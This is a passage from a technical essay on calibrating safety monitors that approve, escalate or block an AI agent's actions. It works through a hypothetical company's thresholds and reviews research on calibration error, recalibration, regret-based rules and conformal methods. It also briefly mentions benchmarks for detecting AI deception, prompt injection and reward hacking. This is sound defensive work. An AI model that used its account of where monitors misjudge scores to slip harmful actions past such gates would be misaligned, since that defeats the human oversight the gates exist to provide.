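| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 25.8% | 0.63 |

NemoGuard and Llama Guard 4 have almost the same ECE, but Llama Guard 4's log loss is more than three times as high, so its mistakes must be far more confident. Lek and colleagues also measured the share of all examples that each model got wrong with more than 90% confidence. LLaDA-Guard was among the lowest on both this measure and ECE. Qwen3Guard's share was substantially higher, although it was the best of the thirteen models at ranking harmful items above harmless ones.

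One of the seven datasets, PHTest, contains only harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about killing a mosquito, so a monitor can err on it only by giving scores that are too high. WildGuard's ECE was 24% on PHTest, compared with 2% on a set of chatbot responses, and Granite Guardian's was 65% compared with 3%. Making a gate more cautious in response to those errors would be the wrong correction, because the scores already overstate the harm.

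A builder can't apply any of these figures to real traffic. In the mixed benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used, at least 13% of the items were harmful, more than 60 times the company's base rate of 0.002. LLaDA-Guard calculates its scores as if harmful and harmless items were equally common. If its reconstruction measurements were otherwise accurate, a score of 0.9 would mean a probability of harm of only about 0.018 at the company's base rate.

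Many commercial monitors return only a verdict, with no score to calibrate. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, therefore trained other models to estimate the probability that a monitor's verdict is right. They tested on each of 13 datasets after training on the other twelve. The best average ECE was 0.206, for a version of Phi-4 that judged the verdicts of GPT-OSS-Safeguard. Trusting every verdict would have given 0.307. The Phi-4 model was better at ranking verdicts than at estimating probabilities, and gave a correct verdict a higher probability than an incorrect one about 78% of the time. This suggests using such estimates to choose which verdicts to escalate, but not as probabilities in a cost formula.

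Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI, is a harder case because its developer trained it to return calibrated probabilities. Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask Jev*, tested whether it could detect failures such as deception, prompt injection and reward hacking. Its ECE was only 0.047 when pooled over the benchmarks, but the median within single benchmarks was 0.168. Small samples explain some of that, since even a perfectly calibrated model would have had a median of 0.074, but Jev's error was larger than chance could plausibly produce on 24 of 31 benchmarks.

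The calibration error came mostly from a mismatch in base rates. Jev ranked items well, but its mean predicted probability of failure typically differed from a benchmark's true failure rate by about 12.5 percentage points. It was too high on some benchmarks and too low on others, so the errors largely cancelled in the pooled figure. A company deploys a monitor on its own traffic, which is more like a single benchmark than like the pool.

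### Correcting the scores

Recalibration maps each raw score to a more accurate probability. The common methods differ mainly in how flexible the mapping is and how many labels it needs.

Temperature scaling divides the log odds of every score by a single parameter, T, so a T above 1 pulls all scores towards 0.5. This suits a monitor that is overconfident everywhere, which the company's monitor is not. Raising a score of 0.005 to 0.015 requires a T of about 1.26, while lowering 0.9 to 0.6 requires about 5.4. Scores in the lowest range need no change, but a T of 1.26 would raise 0.0005 to 0.0025. The monitor would then predict over 230 harmful actions a day in that range, where about 48 occur.

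Platt scaling multiplies the log odds by one fitted parameter and adds another, so it can also shift all scores up or down, which helps when the base rate is wrong. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) used it to calibrate a monitor that checks an AI agent's plans before the agent acts. With 60 labelled plans, Platt scaling reduced the ECE about 6.5-fold, to 0.013. But the test plans came from the same nine synthetic templates as the plans used for fitting, so the calibration error could well be much larger with real agents.

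Isotonic regression can fit any mapping in which a higher raw score never gets a lower probability. When a higher range of scores has a lower observed rate of harm than the range below it, the method merges the two. If the company had found 15 harmful actions per 1,000 in one range and 10 per 1,000 in the next, both would get a probability of 0.0125. Isotonic regression is flexible enough to fit all four of the company's ranges exactly, but it can also fit noise. Hossain and colleagues preferred Platt scaling for that reason, although isotonic regression had a slightly lower mean squared error in their test.

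Contextual calibration needs no labels at all. The builder gives a guard model a blank input, such as a single space, and treats any preference for one answer as bias. The method divides the probability of each answer by its probability on the blank input, then rescales the results to add up to one. Liu and colleagues compared it with temperature scaling, with these average ECEs:

| Guard model and task | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration |
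|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard, prompts | 28.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| Llama Guard 2, prompts | 22.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% |
| WildGuard, prompts | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% |
| Llama Guard, responses | 22.7% | 19.4% | 19.1% |
| MD-Judge, responses | 11.4% | 14.5% | 33.3% |

Temperature scaling did little here, probably because Liu and colleagues fitted T on one small benchmark of several hundred examples and applied it to all the others. It worked much better when they fitted T on 100 labelled examples from the same source as the test data. On one set of prompts, this lowered Llama Guard's ECE from 28.6% to 19.9%, compared with 26.0% using the T from the other benchmark. On responses, it lowered Llama Guard 3's ECE from 11.1% to 8.6%, whereas the T from the other benchmark raised it to 13.0%. Even with the 100 labelled examples, most of the error remained.

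Contextual calibration would work very badly for the company, because it removes a monitor's strong lean toward "safe" as a bias, and that lean is appropriate when almost all actions are harmless. Llama Guard 2 gives a blank input a 98.9% probability of being safe, so the method multiplies the odds of harm for every item by about 90. That lowered its ECE on HarmBench's harmful prompts from 30.3% to 14.8%, but raised it from 13.7% to 39.4% on a benchmark where most prompts were safe. If the company's monitor scored a blank input the same way, a score of 0.0005 would become 0.043, and the gate would send most of the 95,000 lowest-scoring actions to reviewers every day.

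Another method without labels failed on Jev. Guo and colleagues estimated each benchmark's base rate from the scores alone and shifted the probabilities to match. This lowered the median F1 from 0.706 to between 0.571 and 0.690, so labels from the company's own traffic are hard to replace.

### Moving the threshold instead

The company could change its cut-offs instead of recalibrating the scores. After recalibration, its four ranges have probabilities of 0.0005, 0.015, 0.025 and 0.6, so with cut-offs at 0.01 and 0.8, the gate allows the first range and escalates the other three. The gate would make the same decisions on the raw scores if the company lowered the first cut-off to 0.002 and stopped blocking. Either way, the daily cost falls from 11,350 to 9,750.

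Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that adjusting the cut-off is equivalent to recalibrating whenever the calibration curve, which gives the true rate of harm at each raw score, never falls as the score rises. The adjusted cut-off is the raw score at which the true rate reaches the intended threshold. Finding it takes the same information as recalibrating, so in principle neither approach needs fewer labels. If the curve dips, for example because the monitor gives 0.03 to a common but harmless command, recalibration can still reproduce the right decisions, but a single cut-off can't.

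A few labels may be enough to improve a badly placed threshold. Guo and colleagues found that fitting Jev's threshold on ten labelled items per benchmark raised its median F1 from 0.706 to 0.793. Most of the gain came from a few benchmarks where Jev's scores were far too low. On the benchmarks with the most trustworthy labels, the ten-item threshold reduced F1 by 0.025, so a small sample can also make a reasonable threshold worse.

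Neither approach can separate actions that have the same score. Suppose 500 of the 3,000 actions between 0.002 and 0.01 change files on a shared server, and these include 40 of the 45 harmful ones. Then 8% of the 500 are harmful, compared with 0.2% of the other 2,500. The corrected score of 0.015 is accurate for the range as a whole, and the gate escalates all 3,000 at a cost of 3,000. If it could distinguish the two groups, it would escalate the 500 and allow the rest, including 5 harmful actions, for a total cost of 1,000. Failing to separate the groups therefore adds 2,000 a day to the cost, more than the 1,500 that recalibration saved in this range.

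Items with the same score can have different true probabilities, and Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this variation the grouping loss. They show that recalibrating and then applying the right threshold makes the best possible use of the score alone, so any further gain requires more information about the item. The company could fit a separate correction for actions on shared servers, or retrain the monitor. The ECE would not show a need for either, because the corrected range has no calibration gap left.

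### Correcting errors and allowing for uncertainty

The gap of +0.010 for scores between 0.002 and 0.01 has a known direction and an approximate size, so the company should correct those scores and not also treat the gap as a reason for extra caution. If it raised the scores to 0.015 and then lowered its first cut-off by 0.010 to be safe, the cut-off would be zero, and the gate would send all 100,000 actions to reviewers, at a cost of 100,000 a day instead of 9,750.

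Above 0.8, the correction makes the gate less strict, because actions it used to block now go to a reviewer. A rule that tightened the gate whenever ECE rose would also tighten it for this error, even though the monitor was overstating the harm.

Correction removes the gap on the labels used to fit it, so the company needs fresh labels to measure the remaining error. The limited sample also leaves uncertainty. For scores between 0.002 and 0.01, the true rate of harm could be from about 0.009 to 0.025, which is a range that spans the 0.01 cut-off. In the lowest score range, the rate is very uncertain in relative terms, but even the upper end of the interval, 0.0028, is well below the cut-off. Error of known size and direction is a reason to change the scores, while only the error that remains uncertain is a reason for caution, mainly where it could change what the gate should do.

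## Turning the remaining calibration error into a more cautious threshold

After correcting its scores, the company still doesn't know the exact rate of harm behind each one. The most direct way to allow for this is to choose a margin, e, and assume that the true probability of harm could be anywhere from the score minus e to the score plus e. For an action with score s, the highest expected cost of each decision is then:

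- 100(s + e) for allowing it
- 1 for escalating it
- 5(1 − s + e) for blocking it

A gate that minimises this worst-case cost allows the action if s is at most 0.01 − e, blocks it if s is at least 0.8 + e, and escalates it otherwise. The margin e moves both limits by the same amount, but it affects the allow limit more because that limit starts so close to zero. A margin of 0.005 halves the allow limit to 0.005 and only raises the block limit to 0.805. At a margin of 0.01, the gate can allow only actions that score exactly zero. It can still block some actions until the margin reaches 0.2.

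Raising the margin changes nothing until it passes 0.0095, when the number of reviews jumps. All 95,000 actions in the lowest range have a corrected score of 0.0005, so they exceed the allow limit at the same time, and the daily cost rises from 9,750 to 100,000. The gate already escalates the other 5,000 actions, whose corrected scores are 0.015, 0.025 and 0.6. (If the gate kept the raw scores in the lowest range, which run from 0 to 0.002, the jump would be spread over margins from 0.008 to 0.01.) The extra reviews would lower the total cost only if more than 950 of the 95,000 actions were harmful, and the upper end of the company's 95% interval for that number is 269.

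### One margin or several

The company could set e to the largest error consistent with its labels in any range. That error is in the top range, where 60 of 100 labelled actions were harmful and the true rate could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.69. The margin would then be 0.10, and the gate would escalate every action. But this uncertainty affects only 100 actions a day, all of which the gate escalates anyway.

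It makes more sense to use a separate margin for each range, taken from that range's confidence interval. The interval for the lowest range has an upper end of 0.0028, which is below 0.01, so the gate allows those actions. The intervals for the other three ranges are 0.009 to 0.025, 0.017 to 0.037, and 0.50 to 0.69. None of them is entirely below 0.01 or above 0.8, so the gate escalates all three groups. Allowing for the remaining error therefore changes no decisions for this company.

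The result would have been very different if the company had labelled fewer actions. Suppose it had labelled n actions in the lowest range and found no harmful ones. The upper end of the Wilson interval would be 3.84/(n + 3.84), which is below 0.01 only when n is at least 381. With 300 harmless labels and no other evidence, the gate would have to escalate all 95,000 actions. The number of labels needed grows in proportion to the loss from allowing a harmful action. If that loss were 1,000 instead of 100, the company would need about 3,800 harmless labels, and if it were 10,000, about 38,000.

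### Minimising the worst-case regret

The worst-case rule ignores the possibility that the scores are too high and the extra reviews will find nothing. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) proposes a rule that weighs this possibility against the possibility that the scores are too low. It considers a doctor who treats patients whose predicted risk is above some threshold, and who knows nothing about the predictions except that their calibration error is at most α.

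The regret of a threshold is the benefit from the best single threshold, chosen in hindsight, minus the benefit from the threshold the doctor used. Rothblum and Yona look for the threshold that minimizes the worst-case regret over all predictors and populations in which the error is at most α.

For the company, escalating an action corresponds to treating a patient, and allowing it corresponds to not treating. Escalating a harmful action saves 99 and escalating a harmless one wastes 1, so the right threshold for calibrated scores is 0.01, as before. The theorem covers only a choice between two options. A builder could apply it again to the choice between escalating and blocking, but Rothblum and Yona don't prove anything about a gate with both thresholds.

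Let t be the right threshold for calibrated scores. If α is a limit on the maximum calibration error (MCE), the threshold that minimises worst-case regret is

$$\hat{t}_{\text{MCE}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t \le \alpha/2 \\ 2t - \alpha & \text{if } \alpha/2 \le t \le \alpha \\ t & \text{if } \alpha \le t \le 1-\alpha \\ 2t - (1-\alpha) & \text{if } 1-\alpha \le t \le 1-\alpha/2 \\ 1 & \text{if } t \ge 1-\alpha/2 \end{cases}$$

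The proof first shows that it is enough to consider monitors that give every action the same score. Only actions that score between the chosen threshold and the best threshold add regret. An MCE limit applies to each score separately, so replacing all of these actions with copies of the one that adds the most regret keeps the monitor within the limit and can't reduce the regret.

Suppose every action scores s. If the gate allows them all and the true rate of harm is s + α, its regret is 100(s + α) − 1 per action. If it escalates them all and the true rate is s − α, its regret is 1 − 100(s − α) per action. The two regrets are equal when s is 0.01, whatever α is, so the threshold stays at 0.01.

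This balance no longer holds when α is greater than 0.01, because the true rate can't be less than zero. The regret from escalating is then at most 1, while the possible regret from allowing keeps growing with α. The two are equal when s is 0.02 − α, which becomes the threshold. The threshold is 0.005 when α is 0.015, and zero when α is 0.02 or more.

The result is less cautious than one might expect. Rothblum and Yona introduce the problem with a threshold of 0.05 and a patient whose predicted risk is 0.04. Treating a patient who needs it does 19 times as much good as needless treatment does harm, so they find it intuitive to treat this patient in case the prediction is too low. But under their MCE formula, the doctor should treat the patient only if the error could be more than 0.06. The threshold is already as low as 0.05 because of the 19-to-1 ratio, so that ratio isn't a reason to lower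 it further.

If α is instead a limit on the expected calibration error (ECE), the formula is

$$\hat{t}_{\text{ECE}} = \begin{cases} \max\{0,\; 1 + \alpha - \alpha/t\} & \text{if } t < \alpha \\ t & \text{if } \alpha < t < 1-\alpha \\ \min\{1,\; \alpha t/(1-t)\} & \text{if } t > 1-\alpha \end{cases}$$

(The published theorem has the smallest possible score instead of zero, but its proof uses zero, and the difference hardly matters when the scores are finely spaced.) The argument is similar, except that the worst case now needs a monitor that gives two different scores. An ECE limit applies only to the average error, so all the error can fall on a few actions while the scores of the rest are exactly right.

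This makes the ECE rule extremely sensitive. A monitor with an ECE of 0.0101 could be giving a score of zero to 1.01% of all actions even though every action in that group is harmful. Allowing those actions instead of escalating them adds a loss of 99 each, which averages to 1 per action over all traffic. Escalating everything adds an unnecessary loss of at most 1 per action. With any larger ECE, escalating everything therefore has the smaller worst-case regret, and the allow threshold drops to its minimum.

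The table compares the company's allow limit under the three rules.

| Assumed error | Worst-case cost | Worst-case regret, MCE | Worst-case regret, ECE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.01005 | 0 | 0.00995 | 0.00505 |
| 0.0102 | 0 | 0.0098 | 0 |
| 0.015 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ECE rule changes nothing up to an error of 0.01 and closes the allow region completely just above 0.0101. In practice, it works like a switch rather than increasing escalation gradually as the error grows.

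### Which side of the switch real monitors are on

Guard models' published errors are above these limits. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* evaluated 18 guard models on ten benchmarks and found ECEs of 6% to 28% before correction. The best averages in the audits described earlier were 8.8% and 11.4%. The lowest figure comes from *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), where temperature scaling reduced the ECE of a guard model for images and text from 4.3% to 1.5%. Even 1.5% is above 1.01%, so with a threshold of 0.01 the ECE rule would send everything to reviewers.

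The allow threshold falls as the possible harm gets worse, so at an ECE of 1.5% the rule leaves the threshold unchanged only if allowing a harmful action is at most 67 times as bad as a review. At 8.8% the limit is about 11 times, and at 28% it is less than 4. Few people would describe a leaked password or a deleted database as only 11 times as bad as having to check a command. A builder who applied these figures directly would have to stop approving actions automatically wherever the possible harm is severe.

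But the figures come from benchmarks in which harmful items are common, and on the company's traffic the rule has the opposite problem. The uncorrected monitor had an ECE of only 0.0006, so the ECE rule would have left the threshold at 0.01, and the gate would have kept allowing 3,000 actions a day that it should have escalated.

The company's ECE could hardly have been large enough to make a difference. The gap in any range is at most the score plus the true rate of harm, so if both average 0.002 over all traffic, the ECE can't exceed 0.004. When harm is this rare, a monitor whose average score matches the base rate can be wrong about every harmful action and still stay below the limit of 0.01.

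The MCE rule errs in the other direction, by making the threshold too cautious. The same uncorrected monitor had an MCE of 0.3, because of the 100 actions that scored above 0.8, and that would have reduced the allow threshold to zero. Correcting the scores avoids both reviewing all 100,000 actions a day, as this rule would require, and leaving the threshold unchanged, as the other rule would.

Rothblum and Yona designed the rule for someone who knows only the limit on the error, and they note that a different rule might be better for someone who also knows how often each score occurs. The company knows this and has an estimate of its base rate. The ECE rule's allow region closes because of a scenario with at least 1,010 harmful actions a day, but the company's labels suggest there are about 200 a day in total. At that base rate, allowing every action would cost about 20,000 a day, a fifth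 of the cost of escalating them all.

Adjusting the threshold also does little if the scores are nearly all 0 or 1. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* also tested a guard model that reasons before it answers, and 99.8% of its scores were at one of the two extremes. Lowering the allow limit from 0.01 to 0.005 would affect at most 0.2% of the items. When false alarms were limited to 1% of safe items, the reasoning model kept only about a tenth of its recall (the share of harmful items it catches).

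Poor calibration can make a gate too cautious even if nobody uses a formula to make its threshold stricter. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that decides a case automatically only if its confidence is above a threshold, which the developers tuned on separate data. They also trained a version without the part of the loss function that improves calibration, and tuned a threshold for it. That version had a high F1 score on the cases it decided, but it decided far fewer cases than the full model. Its scores meant different things for different kinds of input, so a threshold strict enough for one kind deferred many easy cases of another.

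### Tests on head-injury patients

Rothblum and Yona tested their formulas on data from 2,159 patients in two trials of a treatment for traumatic brain injury. They fitted a logistic regression to predict whether a patient would die within six months, and 23% did. The model was well calibrated overall. When comparing a patient who died with one who survived, it gave the higher risk to the patient who died about 80% of the time.

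They first compared the two formulas over 100 random splits of the data, using the model's actual calibration error on the test patients. The ECE formula did slightly better than the ordinary threshold, but the MCE formula often made decisions worse. The largest error tended to occur at high predicted risks because few patients had them, and this error caused the formula to override the model at low risks, where the model's predictions were useful. The company would have the same problem, because 100 high-scoring actions would determine what happens to the other 99,900.

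In a second test, Rothblum and Yona trained the model on 20% to 80% of the patients and assumed an error of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2. They averaged the results over treatment thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1. With few training patients, the ECE formula improved decisions. With more patients, the model became better calibrated, and assuming a large error lost much of the model's value. The formula helps only if the builder guesses the error roughly right, and someone who could measure the error well could usually correct it instead.

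The third test comes closest to the problem of a monitor given unfamiliar inputs. Rothblum and Yona trained a model without data on which patients had suffered hypoxia (a lack of oxygen) before or at admission. Its calibration was much worse for those patients. At some thresholds, using the model was worse than treating everyone or treating no one. Applying the ECE formula with an assumed error of 0.2 removed almost all of this harm.

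That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the harm disappears mostly when the doctor stops using the model at extreme thresholds. With an error of 0.2, the doctor treats everyone if the ordinary threshold is below about 0.17, treats no one if it is above about 0.83, and decides as before if it is between 0.2 and 0.8. Ignoring the model is sensible if it does worse than treating everyone or no one, but for a gate with a threshold of 0.01, it means reviewing every action.

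These tests also provide little evidence about rare harms. The tested outcome was more than 100 times as common as harm is in the company's traffic, and averaging over all thresholds gives very little weight to those near 0.01.

### When a cautious decision maker should trust the scores

Both of the preceding approaches take the size of the calibration error as their input. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, start instead from a list of ways in which the forecasts are known to be right. Each item on the list is a test, which is a function h that gives a weight to every score. The monitor passes if its errors, weighted by h, average out to zero:

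$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(s)\,(y - s)\big] = 0$$

Here s is the score, and y is 1 if the action is harmful and 0 otherwise. If h is 1 for every score, the monitor passes when its average score equals the base rate of harm. If h is 1 for scores between 0.002 and 0.01 and 0 for all others, the monitor passes when its average score in that range equals the rate of harm there. A monitor that passes every possible test is fully calibrated.

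The company knows which tests the monitor passes and nothing else about its accuracy. It considers every pattern of true rates consistent with those results and chooses the policy that does best in the worst case. If there are no tests, the scores might be meaningless. Allowing an action could then lead to a loss of 100 and blocking it to a loss of 5, while escalating it leads to a loss of 1, so the company should escalate everything. If the monitor passes every test, the company should act on the scores as they are.

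Kiyani and colleagues prove that caution disappears completely between these extremes, once the tests that the monitor passes include one for each available decision. The company needs three such tests, which check that the average score equals the rate of harm among the actions that the scores would lead the gate to allow, among those it would escalate, and among those it would block. This property, called decision calibration, is much weaker than full calibration.

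The proof relies on the expected loss from a decision being linear in the probability of harm. If the gate allows a group of actions, for example, the loss is 100 times the number of harmful ones, however they are distributed within the group. The total loss from following the scores therefore depends only on the rate of harm in each of the three groups, and the tests fix those rates.

Therefore, no pattern of true rates consistent with the tests can raise this policy's expected loss above the loss calculated from the scores. Any other policy would have at least as high an expected loss if the scores were exactly right, so it can't have a better worst case. Passing further tests doesn't change this conclusion.

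The company's uncorrected monitor fails two of its three tests:

| Decision | Actions a day | Harmful according to scores | Harmful according to labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Allow | 98,000 | 62.5 | 92.5 |
| Escalate | 1,900 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Block | 100 | 90 | 60 |

After the correction, the gate allows 95,000 actions and escalates 5,000. The scores predict 47.5 harmful actions among those allowed and 152.5 among those escalated, and both figures match the labels. If they also match on fresh labels, even a very cautious company should keep its thresholds at 0.01 and 0.8.

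This suggests that overall calibration error is the wrong measure for deciding how cautious to be. Suppose the company knew only that the average score equalled the base rate of 0.002. The best policy in Kiyani and colleagues' sense would then be to ignore the scores and allow everything, since 0.002 is less than 0.01. If the company instead knew only that the ECE was at most 0.02, it would escalate everything under Rothblum and Yona's rule. Knowing the average rate of harm, which the ECE doesn't provide, rules out the disaster that escalating everything guards against.

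*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025), a survey of ways to measure calibration error, gives another reason not to rely on a single number. It lists four properties a good measure should have, including being useful for decisions, efficient to measure, and stable when predictions barely change. No known measure has all four, and the ECE has only the first.

### What decision calibration leaves out

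A monitor can pass the test for each decision and still cause avoidable losses. Suppose the lowest score range had contained 17.5 harmful actions a day instead of 47.5. Adding the 45 in the next range would have brought the total below 0.01 to 62.5, as the uncorrected scores predicted. The monitor would have passed the test for allowing, even though the gate would still have allowed 3,000 actions that it should have escalated.

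The theorem still holds here, because it concerns the best policy for someone who knows only the group averages. But the company has labels for each of the two ranges, so it should also test each range separately.

Real monitors also pass these tests only approximately. In an appendix, Kiyani and colleagues show that if each test is off by at most ε, trusting the scores costs at most mLε more per item than the best cautious policy, where m is the number of possible decisions and L is the largest amount by which any decision's cost can change as the probability of harm goes from 0 to 1. For the company, m is 3 and L is 100, so the bound is 300ε. To guarantee an extra cost of less than 1,000 a day, the company would have to know the number of harmful actions in each group to within about 3 a day, but its interval for the lowest score range alone runs from 8 to 269.

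*U-Calibration* (2023) proves a related result for forecasts made one after another. If payoffs are bounded, the regret from trusting the forecasts is at most four times their total calibration error. This guarantee also weakens as the stakes rise, because the bound scales with the size of the payoffs. When the potential harm is severe, rough calibration for the decision does not justify ignoring the remaining error.

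The same appendix supports using separate margins. If the average error in each score range is only approximately zero, the best cautious policy is to assume that the true rate in a range could differ from the average score by up to ε divided by that range's share of the traffic, and to pick the decision with the lowest worst-case loss. This is the rule that allows actions only when the score plus the margin is below 0.01, with a larger margin for ranges that contain fewer actions.

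Kiyani and colleagues also tested how much caution lowers the payoff when a forecast isn't calibrated for the decision. They trained small neural networks to predict daily bicycle rentals and California house prices, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A simulated decision maker then chose one of three levels of staffing or investment. The training method guarantees roughly that the errors are uncorrelated with the predictions, so the cautious policy assumed only that. The table gives the average payoffs.

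| Test data | Bicycles, trusting | Bicycles, cautious | Houses, trusting | Houses, cautious |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 0.474 | 0.463 | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Worst case for the cautious policy | 0.402 | 0.410 | 0.160 | 0.164 |
| Worst case for the trusting policy | 0.393 | 0.412 | 0.155 | 0.166 |

Caution reduced the payoff by 2% to 4% on ordinary data and raised it by 5% to 7% in the trusting policy's worst case. If those were the only two possibilities, the cautious policy would have a higher average payoff only when the worst case happened more than 37% of the time for bicycles and 45% for houses. The researchers constructed the worst cases from the theory, so the experiment shows how large the effect can be but doesn't measure how often real data behave that way.

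The company has to choose whether to prepare for the worst case at all. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu et al., 2025) raises this issue about a related method, which is optimal for people who want the best worst-case outcome but may not suit a particular use. Calibrated probabilities instead let people weigh errors by how much each kind matters to them.

### Adding caution for particular kinds of action

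So far, the company's remaining uncertainty hasn't changed any of its decisions. It could change decisions about a small group of actions within a score range. Gopalan and Hu describe a model that is calibrated for patients in general but not for those with a certain medical history, who are too few to affect the overall error much. In the published version of their paper, Rothblum and Yona (2023) likewise treat α as a limit on the error within a demographic subgroup.

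Suppose 1,000 of the 95,000 lowest-scoring actions each day handle passwords. A random sample of 2,000 labels from that range would include only about 21 of them. Even if all 21 were harmless, the upper end of the interval for this group would be about 0.15, far above the allow limit of 0.01. Unless the company is willing to assume that these actions are as safe as others with the same score, the margin rule requires the gate to escalate all 1,000. Once reviewers have labelled 381 of them and found no harm, the upper end falls below 0.01 and the gate can allow these actions again.

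## Setting the threshold directly from labelled examples

So far the company has used its labels to learn how far the scores are from true probabilities. It could instead use them to find a cut-off at which the gate makes acceptably few mistakes. Conformal methods do this even with a badly calibrated monitor, although a poor monitor usually leaves fewer actions for the gate to decide alone.

The labels must come from a held-out sample, meaning examples not used to build the monitor. The methods also assume that the held-out and future actions are exchangeable, so that reordering them all would not change their joint distribution.

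### A set of possible labels for each action

Split conformal prediction gives each action a set of plausible labels instead of a single verdict. It starts from a measure of how badly a label fits. For an action with score s, the misfit of "harmless" is s and the misfit of "harmful" is 1 − s. If the builder has n held-out examples and will accept a share α of sets that lack the true label, the steps are:

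1. Compute the misfit of the true label for each held-out example.
2. Sort these misfits from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
3. For a new action, put every label with a misfit of at most q into the set.
4. If the set holds only "harmless", allow the action. If it holds only "harmful", block it. If it holds both labels or neither, escalate.

Under exchangeability, the new action's misfit is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. It is therefore at most q with probability at least 1 − α, and when it is, the set contains the true label.

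Suppose α is 10% and the monitor gives every action a random score between 0 and 1. The misfits are then random too, and q is about 0.9. Both labels fit any action that scores between 0.1 and 0.9, so the gate escalates 80% of the traffic. With a better monitor, 90% of the misfits might be below 0.2. The gate would escalate only actions that score between 0.2 and 0.8, which are at most 10% of the traffic. This adjustment doesn't require measuring the ECE, because bad scores produce large misfits in the held-out sample.

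With a random monitor, the gate allows a tenth of the traffic and blocks another tenth, and half of those decisions are wrong. The 10% limit holds only because errors are measured as a share of all traffic, including the 80% that went to reviewers.

The method can also fail to add any caution when harm is rare. The monitor that gives every action a score of 0.002 is as uninformative as the random one, but 99.8% of the company's actions are harmless, so with α at 1% every set contains only "harmless" and the gate allows everything. With the company's own monitor and the same α, the gate would still allow roughly 120 of the 200 harmful actions a day, if harmful actions are spread evenly within each score range.

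### Limiting the share of harmful actions allowed

The company can avoid this by using only harmful examples. It sorts the scores of n harmful held-out actions from lowest to highest and allows a new action only if it scores below the k-th lowest. If the new action is harmful, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places, so the probability that the gate allows it is at most

$$\frac{k}{n+1}$$

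To keep this at or below α, the company sets k to α(n + 1), rounded down. With a limit of 1% and 99 harmful examples, k is 1 and the cut-off is the lowest score among them. With 98 or fewer, k is zero and the gate must not allow anything.

Only the order of the scores matters here. If the monitor divided every score by ten, the cut-off would also be ten times lower and the gate would make the same decisions. With the monitor that gives every action 0.002, the gate now allows nothing, because no action scores below the lowest-scoring harmful example.

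A 1% limit would be expensive for the company. Of the 200 harmful actions a day, 47.5 are in the lowest score range, and the limit permits only 2. If the monitor ranks actions within that range no better than chance, the gate could allow about 4,000 of the 95,000 actions there. Reviewers would have to check the other 96,000 actions, and the total cost would be about 96,200 a day, compared with 9,750 for the gate based on costs, which allows 24% of the harmful actions. A company that insists on 1% either believes that a harmful action costs far more than 100 or needs a better monitor.

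Finding 99 harmful examples is also hard. At a base rate of 0.002, the company would have to label about 49,500 random actions. It already has 101 harmful examples from its earlier labelling, but too many of them have high scores. Only 1 of the 101 comes from the lowest range, which contains 24% of harmful actions. If the company used that example's score as its cut-off, it would let through, on average, about 12% of harmful actions instead of 1%.

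Limiting the average rate at which harmful items get through also doesn't ensure that the gate refuses the particular items it should always refuse. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) tested this kind of rule on a gate that grants or refuses access requests. With the limit at 5%, the gate granted 4.6% of the requests that should have been refused under fixed policy. When the researchers replaced the model behind the gate with an adversarial one that always favoured granting access, that share rose to 39%. A fixed rule should deny any action that must never go through.

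### Conformal risk control

Some harmful actions are much worse than others, and conformal risk control lets the builder take this into account. The builder gives each action a loss, for example 1 for allowing a leaked password, 0.1 for allowing the deletion of a temporary folder, and 0 for anything harmless or escalated. Let λ be the gate's level of caution, Lᵢ(λ) the loss on held-out example i at that level, and B the largest possible loss. The method picks the lowest λ for which

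$$\frac{L_1(\lambda) + \dots + L_n(\lambda) + B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

and the expected loss on the next action is then at most α. The extra B stands for the next action, whose loss nobody knows yet. As *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) explains, the standard method assumes the worst about it. With a loss of 1 for every allowed action in a sample of harmful examples, the formula gives the same cut-off as the ranking rule.

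According to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), the loss on every example must not rise as λ increases, and some level of caution must bring it down to α. The company therefore can't use its total cost as the loss, because spending on reviews rises as the gate becomes more cautious. It has to set a limit on harm and then see how many reviews it needs to meet that limit.

If the sample is ordinary traffic, the limit on the share of all actions that are both harmful and allowed has to be very small to be useful. A 1% limit would not constrain the company, because allowing everything gives a share of only 0.2%. With a limit of 0.05%, or 50 actions a day, the company would need to label at least 1,999 randomly chosen actions before the gate could allow anything. It would typically need about 40,000 to allow the whole lowest range, which contains 47.5 harmful actions a day.

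*Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used conformal risk control to decide when to send out a language model's answer and when to withhold or escalate it. The method scores each answer by how closely it agrees with other answers to the same question. It needs labels only to set the threshold, so it can then run without knowing which later answers are correct.

### A guarantee for the threshold in use

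All these limits are averages over future actions and over the held-out samples the company might have drawn, but the company draws only one sample. If it sets its cut-off at the lowest score among 99 harmful examples, the gate has a 37% chance of letting through more than 1% of harmful actions, and about a 5% chance of letting through more than 3%. Samples that happen to give stricter cut-offs balance these out in the average.

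Learn-then-Test gives a guarantee about the threshold that the builder actually ends up with. The builder lists the candidate thresholds before looking at the labels. For each one, the method tests the hypothesis that the error rate is above α. If the sample contains N relevant examples and K errors at that threshold, the p-value is the probability of seeing K errors or fewer when the true rate is exactly α:

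$$p = \Pr\big[\text{Binomial}(N, \alpha) \le K\big]$$

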